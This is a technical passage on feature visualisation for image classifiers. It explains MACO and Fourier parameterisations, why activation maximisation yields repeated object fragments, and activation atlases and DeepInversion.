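5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made 2,560 updates.

The sigmoid is a nonlinear change of coordinates, but because it is strictly increasing, it does not move any peak of the objective that lies strictly inside the colour range. It cannot produce pure black or pure white, which would require infinite inputs.

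The weights slow the growth of fine detail but don't prevent it. If a coefficient's gradient always pointed the same way, Adam would move $z$ by about $2{,}560 \times 0.05 = 128$ over the whole run. This would change the image before the sigmoid by 128 for a wave of frequency 1 and by 4 for a wave of frequency 32. If the gradient instead kept changing sign, as one would expect for a pattern that depends on exact alignment, the steps would largely cancel and neither wave would change much.

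### Acceleration or regularisation?

Olah and colleagues thought the new images looked much better and developed faster, but they warned that a fair comparison was difficult because each method needs its own settings. They were also unsure why the method worked. The new coordinates might only speed up the search, in which case ordinary gradient ascent would eventually reach the same image. Or they might act as a regulariser and steer the search to different, more natural peaks.

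They had one observation supporting each view. Ordinary gradient ascent seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was slow rather than stuck at a poor local maximum. But the preconditioner reduced high-frequency patterns even when they turned off all the other regularisers.

The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks. After any fixed number of steps, a method that builds up coarse waves 32 or 1,024 times as fast will produce an image with a smaller share of fine detail, even if it would reach the same noisy peak after a million steps. Separating the two explanations would require running both searches until they stopped improving, which the first observation shows would take impractically long. The distinction may matter little in practice, because people stop the search after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Stopping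 early acts as regularisation, since the image lacks whatever the search would have added last.

If the method's benefit depends on fine detail appearing late in optimisation, that benefit will be lost with a network whose gradients push strongly and consistently towards fine detail.

### High frequencies in a vision transformer

Fel and colleagues found that this happens in a vision transformer (ViT). They used the 2017 parameterisation to maximise the logit of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, made ten images per class, and averaged the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients over the images. They computed the same average over the ImageNet training photographs. The optimised images had far more energy in the high frequencies than the photographs did. They did not see this with older networks such as LeNet or VGG, a convolutional network from 2014.

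Fel and colleagues conjecture that boosting low frequencies may stop working when a network is too deep. The comparison between VGG and a ViT cannot confirm this, because the two differ in much more than depth. People had usually handled deeper networks by adding more random transformations, but Fel and colleagues report that no number of them makes the method work on modern architectures.

*The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (Garity, Fel and colleagues, 2024), a later study with some of the same authors, suggests that transformers rely less on fine detail than older networks do, at least for photographs, although the earlier findings might suggest the opposite. For each of more than 150 models, Garity, Fel and colleagues computed heat maps of the important pixels, took the Fourier spectrum of those maps and calculated the average frequency, weighted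 by energy. More accurate models had lower averages, and at equal accuracy transformers tended to have lower averages than convolutional networks.

The two results are compatible because they concern different images. The heat maps describe how a model behaves on real photographs. Activation maximisation starts from noise and moves wherever the score rises, into regions that training never covered, and a model can be steady on photographs while still responding strongly to fine patterns out there. So the excess of high frequencies is real, in the sense that the network does respond to it, but it is poor evidence about how the network recognises an ordinary shark. (The heat-map measure is itself indirect, as a finely speckled map need not mean that the model uses fine texture.)

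### Fixing the magnitudes

MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, takes away the search's control over wave strength altogether. Fel and colleagues write each coefficient in its polar form, $re^{i\varphi}$, and set $r$ to the average magnitude of that wave in a set of natural images such as ImageNet:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|, \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\, \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\,s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\big]$$

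They compute $r$ once and can then use it for any class and any network. The search has half as many numbers to adjust, because each complex coefficient now contributes only its angle. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose every phase at random. With natural magnitudes and random phases, the starting image looks like soft, cloudy noise.
2. Apply the inverse transform to $re^{i\varphi}$ to get an image.
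3. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the colour values, then cut out a random crop, on average about 25% of the image, and resize it for the network.
4. Compute the unit's activation and its gradient with respect to the phases.
5. Move the phases in the direction that raises the activation, and add the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel to a running total.
6. Repeat for 256 steps, using NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.0.

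Crops and noise are the only two transformations left. A crop also enlarges what it contains. A wave with 64 cycles across the image has only 16 cycles across a crop a quarter as wide, so fine detail in the full image reaches the network as a coarser pattern. The default settings in Xplique, the software library that contains the method, go further than the paper, according to its documentation page *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*. The program averages over 32 crops at each step, and the crops shrink steadily from 50% of the image size to 5%. For the default image of 512 by 512 pixels, the last crops are only about 26 pixels wide. Two images labelled MACO may therefore come from noticeably different optimisation procedures.

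The choice of phase over magnitude is based on experiments with human vision. When the phases of one photograph are combined with the magnitudes of another, people usually recognise the object in the photograph that supplied the phases. But Guyader and colleagues, in one of the five studies that Fel and colleagues cite, concluded that people categorise whole scenes at a glance from the magnitudes. Garity and colleagues tested neural networks by exchanging phases between images in a set of 5,000. They found that more accurate models relied more on phase, but the best model reached only about half of human performance.

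### What the constraint fixes and what it leaves open

MACO is not a preconditioner. The 2017 parameterisation can still produce practically any image, but MACO can only produce images with one particular set of magnitudes, and the highest peaks of the score may not be among them. In exchange, it needs no penalty term. For a row of $N$ pixels that wraps around at the ends,

$$\sum_p x_p^2 = \sum_k r_k^2, \qquad \sum_p (x_{p+1}-x_p)^2 = \sum_k 4\sin^2\!\Big(\frac{\pi k}{N}\Big)\, r_k^2$$

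The first quantity is the L2 penalty, and the second measures roughness, much as total variation does. Neither depends on the phase, so the search cannot change them. Fixing the magnitudes therefore sets the overall contrast and roughness to natural values, with no $\lambda$ to tune. Fel and colleagues describe this as removing the need for explicit regularisation. That is fair with respect to penalties, but the user still has to choose the crop size, noise level and number of steps.

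The constraint applies only to the image as a whole. The search can line up the crests of many waves in one place, which concentrates strong detail there and leaves the rest smoother. It can also arrange a natural amount of fine detail into a pattern that only the network recognises. The formula doesn't limit how many times an object appears, so whether MACO prevents repetition is a separate question.

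A drawback of MACO is that it gives every image the average spectrum of ImageNet, which belongs to no particular photograph. A picture of a picket fence, for example, has an unusually strong wave at the spacing of the pickets, and MACO cannot strengthen that wave. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the natural spectrum to expose a spurious feature that a model has learned.

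### The transparency map

Each wave extends over the entire image, so shifting its phase to sharpen a fin in one corner also changes the light and dark bands everywhere else. Because the waves' strengths are fixed, the search cannot leave the background blank. MACO images therefore contain a good deal of material that nobody should interpret.

Fel and colleagues use the running total from the fifth step to hide it. By the chain rule, the gradient for the phases passes through the pixels anyway:

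$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \varphi}$$

The program therefore gets $\partial s/\partial x$ without extra computation. It sums the absolute values of this gradient over all the steps to form a map $\alpha$ with one value per pixel, and makes pixels with low values transparent when it displays the image. This gives some indication of which parts of the image matter most to $s$. The idea resembles SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages input gradients over many noisy copies of a photograph.

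The map shows only approximately which parts of the finished picture produce the activation. It includes gradients from the early steps, when the image was still mostly formless. A large gradient at a pixel also means that changing the pixel would have changed the score, which is not quite the same as the pixel contributing to it. The map can also make an image look cleaner than it is, because a viewer sees an isolated object on a plain background while the network received the whole picture.

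### Activation against naturalness

Fel and colleagues removed the components one after another to find out what each contributes. They used FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes, and measured the logit that the images reached and two distances from real images. FID compares the whole set of visualisations with a set of photographs, using another network's features. The plausibility score compares each visualisation with photographs of its class in the layers of a network. Lower values on both measures mean that the visualisations are closer to real images.

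| Method | Logit | FID | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 | 571.7 |
| without the transparency map | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| also without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| also without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |
| 2017 Fourier method | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
| without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |

Removing the crops and noise more than doubles the logit, from 5.05 to 11.7, but makes the images much less like photographs, with FID rising from 208.1 to 324.5. The 2017 method behaves the same way. Without the transformations, the search finds images that activate the class far more strongly than recognisable ones do. Each transformation gives up some of that activation for a more natural picture, and the person running the method chooses how far to go. Part of the difference in logit is expected, since a search that maximises the average over crops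 and noise does not maximise the score of a single unaltered image. Even so, a high logit is clearly no sign of a good visualisation.

With all transformations removed, the table shows little difference between MACO and the 2017 Fourier method. MACO reaches a logit of 11.7 against 12.4, with a slightly better plausibility score and a slightly worse FID. On this evidence, natural magnitudes alone do little to make an image look natural. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO benefits more from transformations than the Fourier method does. The results support that, but MACO used crops and noise while the Fourier method used the set from Lucid, so some of MACO's advantage may come from the crops.

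Görgün and colleagues later ran both methods with the same crops, noise and optimiser, changing only how the magnitudes were treated. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, fixing the magnitudes improved FID on four of five networks, for example from 422 to 361 on ResNet50. On DenseNet121, it slightly worsened FID, from 410 to 419, and the network assigned the intended class to 9% of the MACO images but 16% of the Fourier ones. The constraint seems to help in most cases, but the comparison may be unfair to the older method because it used MACO's learning rate of 1.0, which is 20 times the rate in the 2017 recipe.

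The choice of unit can matter more than either. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* used MACO to visualise the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, and tested whether the images preserved what had led to the prediction. On a ViT, top-1 accuracy was 0.11 with neurons and 0.99 when the same search targeted SAE features. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, neurons did better, with 0.92 against 0.83 for SAE features. The Fourier magnitudes were natural in every case, but on the ViT this helped little when the search targeted neurons.

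## Why the images repeat

Images made by activation maximisation often show many fragments of an object and no complete one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, described ostrich heads without bodies and eyes without faces. A typical training photograph for the class "beacon" shows one lighthouse, but the synthetic images they compared showed several, or patches of several. Fel and colleagues (2023) described repeated patterns as a common flaw in visualisations. Görgün and colleagues saw them in images made with both the 2017 Fourier method and MACO, on ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-L-32. All three groups judged the repetition by eye.

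MACO's transparency map helps only a little, because a copy that raises the score has large gradients and usually stays visible.

Several causes probably act together. Experiments support some of them, while others follow only from the mathematics of the network or the search.

### A score that adds up evidence

With global average pooling, the class score is also the average of the evidence at each position. For a 7 by 7 grid,

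$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} e_c(i,j), \qquad e_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j)$$

where $b_c$ is a constant and $e_c(i,j)$, the quantity that a class activation map displays, is the evidence for class $c$ in one cell of the grid. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses an equivalent formula to read a separate prediction from every cell.

Suppose an ostrich covers 9 of the 49 cells, with evidence of 20 in each, and the other cells contain no evidence. The ostrich adds $9 \times 20 / 49 = 3.7$ to the logit. If ostrich parts fill all 49 cells with the same evidence, they add 20. Every newly filled cell adds 0.41. To reach 20 with a single ostrich, the search would have to raise the evidence in each of its 9 cells to about 109, which may be impossible.

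The gradient is likewise the average of the gradients of all 49 cells, and a cell's share does not shrink when another cell already contains a perfect ostrich. A faint ostrich-like smudge in a corner therefore grows along with the ostrich in the middle. This fits the explanation by Nguyen and colleagues that each step both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and draws new fragments, and that the gradient mixes these two changes inseparably. The pooling formula also helps explain why new fragments raise the score.

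The formula is exact, but using it to explain the repeated objects is an inference. Some of Karjauv's measurements on real photographs support it. ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of ImageNet validation images correctly, but the correct class had the highest score in only 33.7% of the cells that overlapped the object's bounding box. A photograph therefore leaves much of the grid where its class doesn't score highest, and a synthetic image can fill that space with evidence for the class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the same network classified 7.2% of the images correctly, but the correct class scored highest in at least one cell in 38.9% of them, though this second test is lenient because one cell is enough. Averaging across cells can evidently outweigh the evidence from a small object, and in activation maximisation the same averaging favours filling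 the whole picture with evidence for the class.

Max pooling would remove this incentive, because if the network kept only the largest value of each feature map, a second identical ostrich would add nothing. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* argues that training with average pooling rewards a network for finding every distinctive part of an object, while with max pooling one part is enough. The paper reports that GoogLeNet classified almost equally well either way, with top-1 errors of 35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for max pooling. Running activation maximisation on two such networks and counting the copies would test the pooling explanation directly.

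The example above treats the cells as independent, but their receptive fields, the regions of the image they respond to, overlap. Nearby copies can therefore strengthen or weaken one another. In one of Karjauv's examples, ResNet-50 labelled patches of a web "spider web". When a plain mask covered the spider's position, some neighbouring patches changed to "garden spider". The same change occurred when an image generator had first removed the spider, so the mask itself seems to have caused it. This is a single photograph, but it shows that the evidence in one cell can depend on what lies next to it. The search may therefore do better with some space between copies than with as many copies as possible.

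### Networks that do not average

Average pooling cannot be the only cause, because images also repeated when Nguyen and colleagues used CaffeNet, which ends in three fully connected layers with separate weights for each position. A plausible reason is that a fully connected layer also sums contributions from all positions. Training photographs show ostriches in different places, so many positions probably acquire weights that favour ostriches, and nothing in the sum limits the image to one ostrich.

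Vision transformers need a slightly different argument. Some of them average their patches at the end, and then the formula above applies with patches in place of cells. Others use a class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from the patches and feeds the classifier. It gathers this information by attention: the network gives each patch a match score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the contents of the patches using those weights. If $n$ of 49 patches contain ostrich parts with a match score of $m$, and the rest have a score of 0, the ostrich patches receive a share of

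$$\frac{n e^m}{n e^m + 49 - n}$$

| Match score $m$ | 1 ostrich patch | 9 ostrich patches | 49 ostrich patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Attention behaves like average pooling when matches are weak, so copies help a lot, and more like max pooling when matches are strong, so one patch is nearly enough. A real transformer has many attention steps in many layers, so this calculation only indicates that copies can help, and that they help less when attention is sharp.

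Attention also lets one object influence the entire grid. Karjauv found that Swin, a transformer that averages its patches, predicted the object's class in at least one background cell in 89.2% of ImageNet photographs. When a mask hid the object, this fell to 35.8%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 34.5% and 28.7%. Much of Swin's background evidence seems to come from the object, although masks are unnatural and could also disturb the predictions. If so, a transformer should need fewer copies, because a single ostrich can already produce ostrich evidence elsewhere in the grid. But Görgün and colleagues saw strong repetition with ViT-L-32, so how the search works probably matters too.

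### What the search contributes

The search starts from random noise, which contains weak, accidental resemblances to the target in many places. The gradient strengthens all of them at once, so one search behaves like many local searches. This explanation is an inference, but Nguyen and colleagues found indirect support for it. When they smoothed the image heavily during the search, they usually got one blurry object in the centre. Heavy smoothing erases small fragments before they can develop, so only a large enough object remains.

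Objects can repeat even when the search does not start from noise. In two cases that Nguyen and colleagues show, it started from an unaltered training photograph from the ostrich class. The search kept the general type of scene but redrew the birds, and both results contain more than one.

Random cropping can strongly favour images that repeat a pattern. Suppose each crop is a quarter as wide and as high as the image, and an object is a tenth as wide and as high. The crop's left edge can fall anywhere along 75% of the image's width, but the crop contains the whole of a centred object only if the edge falls within a particular 15% of the width. The chance of this is 0.2 horizontally and the same vertically, or 0.04 for both. A 5 by 5 grid of copies, spaced 15% of the width apart, puts a whole copy in every crop. If only whole copies count towards the score, the grid's average score is 25 times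 that of the single object.

The search could also produce one enormous object, so that each crop shows part of it, but many of those parts, such as an ostrich's plain back, would provide little evidence for the class.

MACO crops this tightly, so the effect may be strong there. The ablation by Fel and colleagues doesn't settle this, because none of its measures counts copies. Nguyen and colleagues saw repeated fragments even when total variation was the only regulariser, with no random shifting or cropping, which is evidence that repetition doesn't require crops. Adding random crops of 227 by 227 pixels from a canvas of 272 by 272 did not stop the repetition.

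The images may also repeat because the canvas is large. Fel and colleagues evaluated images of 512 by 512 pixels. A network learns what an ostrich looks like at the sizes common in its training photographs. If a crop a quarter as wide as the canvas has to look like such a photograph, an ostrich that fills the crop covers only a sixteenth of the canvas, leaving fifteen more regions of that size in which the search can draw something useful. This too is an inference, and one could test it by shrinking the canvas while keeping the network and the crop size in pixels fixed.

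### Texture and mixed appearances

Repetition could also arise if the classifier responds mainly to texture, because a patch of feathers would then have much the same effect anywhere in the image. Karjauv cites earlier work in which a model classified images accurately from local cues while largely ignoring their arrangement. Cadena, Weis and colleagues examined individual units in VGG-19, a convolutional network, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background regardless of the lines' position or direction, so an image filled with grid lines represents that unit accurately. Position did matter for another unit in the same layer, which responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field.

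These units sit in an early layer, and the classifier's final score may depend on image properties that they ignore. Cadena and colleagues also found far less invariance to position in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, yet that network's class images still repeat. Texture detectors in early layers are therefore unlikely to explain the repetition alone, although later layers could still respond to texture.

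The last possible cause is that a class has several appearances. Bell peppers, for example, can be red, green or yellow, whole or cut open. Nguyen and colleagues called these appearances facets and suggested that different parts of the image might develop towards different facets, producing a jumble of incompatible pieces.

Their own tests give this idea mixed support. Starting the search from an average of similar photographs produced more coherent images, as the idea predicts. But when they started from a blend of two photographs with different facets, the search often settled on one facet instead of combining them. Mixed facets also cannot explain why an image contains many nearly identical copies, though they are a better explanation for fragments that do not match.

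### Why natural frequencies leave room for copies

The 2017 Fourier method and MACO both control the strength of waves, which leaves the number of objects open.

Suppose an image consists of one part on a blank background, with Fourier coefficients $P(u,v)$. Moving the part changes only the phases. If $N$ copies of the part stand at positions $(a_n, b_n)$, the coefficients become

$$X(u,v) = P(u,v)\,A(u,v), \qquad A(u,v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{-2\pi i\,(u a_n/W + v b_n/H)}$$

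The factor $A$ depends only on where the copies are. For a single copy, its magnitude is 1 at every frequency. The table shows what happens for a row of pixels in which the part is one bright pixel.

| Positions of the bright pixels | Magnitude of $A$, starting at frequency 0 |
|---|---|
| 0, in a row of 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 2 and 4, in a row of 6 | 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 and 3, in a row of 7 | 3, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 |

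Regular spacing removes most of the waves. MACO cannot produce an exactly periodic tiling because its magnitudes, which are averages over many photographs, are not zero at those frequencies. But the irregular arrangement in the last row strengthens every wave by the same factor, except at frequency 0, which only sets the average brightness. Dividing the contrast of the three pixels by 1.41 makes the other waves exactly as strong as they are with one pixel, so a constraint on their magnitudes cannot distinguish the two images.

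This example is unusually neat. For copies placed independently and at random, the average of $|A|^2$ is $N$ at every frequency except 0, but the values for any one arrangement scatter around that average. The search has to correct for these differences to meet MACO's constraint exactly, by varying the copies or adding something to the background. It can do both because it can set every phase.

MACO fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, so $N$ copies that don't overlap must each have $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the contrast of a single one. If evidence rises in proportion to contrast, the total evidence is $N \times 1/\sqrt{N} = \sqrt{N}$ times that of a single copy. For example, 25 copies would each have a fifth of the contrast but together provide five times the evidence. In a real network, very faint copies may fail to activate the filters, so the gain must stop at some number of copies. Even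 so, a fixed spectrum combined with average pooling tends to favour several copies over one.

The 2017 method is even less able to prevent repetition. A second eye is made up of the same mixture of coarse and fine waves as the first, so weights that depend only on frequency affect both equally.

### Starting from similar photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by changing where the search begins. Their method, multifaceted feature visualisation, produces a separate image for each facet of a class:

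1. Run about 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the layer just before the class scores.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest cluster centre.
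4. For each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest to its centre.
5. Start activation maximisation from this blurry average instead of noise.

For "bell pepper" the method produced separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store" it produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. The network sometimes gave another class more confidence than the target. For example, its top labels for two of the grocery-store images were "custard apple" and "fig". This reflects the training data, in which many photographs of grocery stores show little except produce.

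The images had more natural colours and a more coherent layout, and they still repeated, but less. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that an average photograph might help by supplying a rough arrangement of colours for the search to fill in, or by containing faint traces of the 15 photographs, one or more of which the search recovers. The objects produced often didn't follow the visible outlines and differed from them in size, which favours the first explanation, but they considered the evidence inconclusive.

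In either case, some of the composition comes from the photographs. ImageNet pictures usually have one object in the middle, and so does their average, so a single centred object in the result is weak evidence that the network requires one. But the search for "ostrich" still produced ostriches when it started from an average of photographs that mostly showed wild dogs, cows and giraffes, so the starting image doesn't determine everything.

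### Drawing in the centre first

The same paper introduced centre-biased regularisation, a more direct way to limit the number of objects. It starts with heavy smoothing, which tends to leave one blurry object, and is then meant to sharpen that object without adding new ones.

The search has five phases. In each of the first three, the program makes 150 updates, with less smoothing and smaller steps each time. The canvas grows from 227 to 272 and then to 327 pixels across, and the program takes crops only from near the centre. In the fourth phase, it makes 30 updates to the central region, using only the middle 127 by 127 pixels of the gradient. In the last phase, it makes ten updates with crops from anywhere, so that the edges do not look much blurrier than the centre.

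Nguyen and colleagues report that the method produces far fewer duplicated fragments but does not guarantee a single object. In one example, it drew one milk can without surroundings. When it started from an average photograph with a blurry brown surface, it drew a milk can on a table. Combining the two techniques did not clearly improve on multifaceted visualisation alone, perhaps because the average photograph already provides a centred layout.

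Centre-biased updates produce fewer copies with the same network and class, which shows that the search procedure affects the number of copies. The bias also limits what one can conclude from the images, because the method would tend to draw one object in the middle even when the network recognises a class by many objects together, such as the apples in a grocery store.

### Making images differ from one another

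A diversity term has a different purpose, although it too deals with the several appearances of a unit's target. It applies to a group of images that the program optimises together. *Feature Visualization* computes a Gram matrix for each image, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} f_i(x,y)\,f_j(x,y)$$

It then adds the following term to the objective, where $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the matrices of two images, written out as lists of numbers:

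$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert}$$

Each fraction is close to 1 when two images have similar textures, so maximising $C$ makes the textures differ more. The ordinary visualisation of one unit suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the diverse versions had no eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur texture. Dataset examples, including a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, broadly confirmed this.

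This term does not reduce repetition within an image, because it only compares images with each other, and that comparison can hardly detect repetition. Suppose one image contains an ostrich on a blank background and another contains ten identical ostriches that do not affect each other's activations. Every entry in the second Gram matrix is ten times as large, but dividing by the lengths cancels the factor. The fraction is 1, as it would be for two identical images, so the term would not reward replacing ten ostriches with one. *Feature Visualization* also warns that the pressure to differ may cause unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, to appear.

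Cadena and colleagues encourage diversity differently, by maximising the smallest distance between any two images in the group, measured in the activations of the preceding layer. Maximising the average distance would work less well. If a unit responds to stripes in any position, the average is largest when half the images have stripes at one position and half at the opposite one, so the group shows only two cases. The smallest distance is largest when the images are spread evenly over all positions. For each unit, they choose the largest diversity weight that keeps the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

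They also avoid one cause of repetition by maximising a unit at a single position, in an image exactly as large as the unit's receptive field. They explain that maximising the entire feature map would make the image insensitive to shifts by construction, so they could not tell whether the individual unit had this property. Similarly, one could visualise a class by maximising the evidence $e_c(i,j)$ in one cell instead of the average over all 49, so that the other cells contribute nothing. In a deep network, that cell's receptive field may still cover much of the image, so some repetition could remain. The amount that remained would indicate how far pooling was responsible.

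### An artefact or a fact about the score

One can regard the repetition as an artefact of the method. The training photographs rarely show such repetition, and centre-biased updates can remove most of the copies without changing the network. The pooling argument also applies to every class, so we can learn almost nothing about ostriches in particular from the many copies.

One can also regard the repetition as a true finding about the function that the network computes. If a dozen ostrich heads give a higher logit than one ostrich, a high score does not require a single, complete object. Because average pooling discards positions, the classifier can detect a head attached to the wrong end of a body only if earlier layers have already registered the error.

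Two more observations favour this second reading. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised "fishing reel" from starting images of a fish on grass, the search added more fish instead of reels. Fish evidently raised the reel score, and the repetition made this easy to see. Karjauv found that, with the ball hidden, Swin still predicted "basketball" in at least one background cell in 96% of real photographs of that class. The players and the court apparently led to this prediction, so the object itself may be unnecessary in such classes.

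Nguyen and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion, taking their more coherent images as evidence that classifiers learn the global structure and context of objects. The images show that the network accepts such structure and can help to fill it in, but not that the network requires it, particularly since averaged photographs supplied the initial layout.

The number of copies probably reflects pooling and the search more than the class. The content of each copy is more informative, but a missing part is easy to misread. Suppose an ostrich covers two cells with its head and seven with its body, and that the head gives evidence of 20 per cell and the body 5. A grid filled with whole ostriches would average $(2 \times 20 + 7 \times 5)/9 = 8.3$ per cell, while a grid filled with heads would average 20. The search would leave out the bodies even though they count in favour of "ostrich".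 Heads without bodies therefore show that the head provides more evidence per cell, but not whether the network uses the body when it classifies a photograph.

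## Matching the hidden activations of real images

Activation maximisation has no natural end point, because a higher score always counts as an improvement. This is one reason an image with ten ostrich heads can score higher than an image with one. An alternative is to record the activations that real photographs produce in the hidden layers and search for a synthetic image with similar activations. This method penalises activations that are too high as well as those that are too low.

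The search now minimises a mismatch:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \Big[\sum_l D\big(f_l(x), A_l\big) + \lambda R(x)\Big]$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the synthetic image's activations in layer $l$, $A_l$ is the recorded activations of real images, and $D$ measures the difference between them. Existing methods differ mainly in how much information about the activations $D$ compares. Activation atlases use one averaged activation vector, DeepInversion uses the mean and variance of each channel, and VITAL uses all the values in each channel.

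### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of everything that one layer of a network represents. They worked with InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run one million training photographs through the network. From each photograph, record the activations of all the channels at one random position. In a layer with 512 channels, this gives a list of 512 numbers.
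2. Arrange the million lists on a flat map with UMAP, which places similar items close together, as t-SNE does.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average and display it in its cell.

For the last step, let $v$ be the average list of a cell and $h$ the activations of the synthetic image at one position. The search maximises

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n} = (h\cdot v)\cos^n\theta$$

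where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$. The activations $(4, 3)$ have a dot product of 4 with $v$, and the activations $(3, 0)$ have a dot product of 3. With $n = 0$, the search prefers $(4, 3)$, although its second channel is silent in the real average. With $n = 2$, the scores are 2.56 and 3, so the closer match wins. The score still grows with the length of $h$, so this is really activation maximisation in a direction that photographs supply.

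In a middle layer, the atlas runs from animal heads through fur, legs and bare ground to beaches and open water. Carter and colleagues also estimated how much each cell contributes to each class by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the class logit. They could then hide the cells that don't contribute to a given class. For "fireboat", the remaining cells showed windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows contributed more to "streetcar" than to "fireboat".

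The group tested predictions based on some of these pictures. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the label changed to the predicted class in about two cases out of five. They also pasted in patches of random noise, to check that a patch did more than cover up the original object. These tests are stronger evidence than a recognisable picture, because they link the picture to the network's behaviour. However, the group selected the examples, tested one network, and acknowledged that not every comparison yields a working patch.

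An atlas averages the activations in each cell, so if a cell contains activations from dog ears and cat ears, its image depicts something in between. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid can hide important features this way. An atlas also leaves out anything absent from the sampled photographs, and because each list comes from a single position, it doesn't show how the parts of an object fit together.

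### Atlases and class visualisations in pathology

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of picture for classifiers of tissue images. Each classifier was UNI, a vision transformer for pathology, with a final layer that they trained. One distinguished nine types of colorectal tissue, and others distinguished up to eleven types of cancer.

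For the class visualisations, they maximised the class logit by adjusting Fourier coefficients for 8,192 steps. For the atlases, they recorded the class token in layer 14 of 24, arranged the recordings with t-SNE and averaged them in a grid of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells. They then searched for an image that minimised the squared distance to each average $f^*$:

$$\lVert f_l(x) - f^*\rVert_2^2$$

This objective fixes the strength of the activations as well as their pattern, so overshooting the target increases the loss.

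Four pathologists labelled the images independently. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. On the nine tissue types, kappa was 0.75 for real scans, 0.58 for atlas images and 0.31 for class visualisations. Fat and lymphocytes remained recognisable in the class visualisations, but the pathologists often disagreed about connective tissue and smooth muscle.

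The comparison doesn't establish that matching real activations produces clearer images than maximising a logit, because the atlases used a middle layer and the class visualisations used the output. Gustav and colleagues treat agreement among the four pathologists as a sign of consistent interpretation, not as validation of the model. Pathologists could agree about an image that misrepresents what the network computes.

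In the study's summary, kappa is 0.82 for coarse groups of cancers and 0.11 for subclasses. These figures come from different sets of cancers, so the difference reflects both finer labels and more classes. Finer labels alone reduced kappa from 0.82 to 0.59 in the smallest set, and from 0.37 to 0.11 across all eleven types. Gustav and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to real similarities between the cancers, since the experts also agreed less about real scans of these types.

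### DeepInversion and stored statistics

An average describes the centre of a group of activations but not their spread. DeepInversion matches the variance as well as the average, and it doesn't require photographs. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Dreaming to Distill* to generate training images for a new network when the original dataset is unavailable.

The method relies on batch normalisation layers, which many convolutional networks contain. During training, such a layer normalises each channel's activations over a batch of images by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these means and variances, so every such layer in a trained network stores a summary of the training data.

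DeepInversion optimises a whole batch of images $x$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(x,c) + \alpha_{TV}TV(x) + \alpha_{L2}\lVert x\rVert_2 + \alpha_f\sum_l\Big(\lVert\mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\rVert_2 + \lVert\sigma_l^2(x)-\hat\sigma_l^2\rVert_2\Big)$$

The class loss $\mathcal{L}(x,c)$ is typically $-\log P_c$, averaged over the batch, where $c$ is the label assigned to each image. The next two terms are the total variation and L2 penalties. In the sum, $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of each channel over the batch, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are their stored values.

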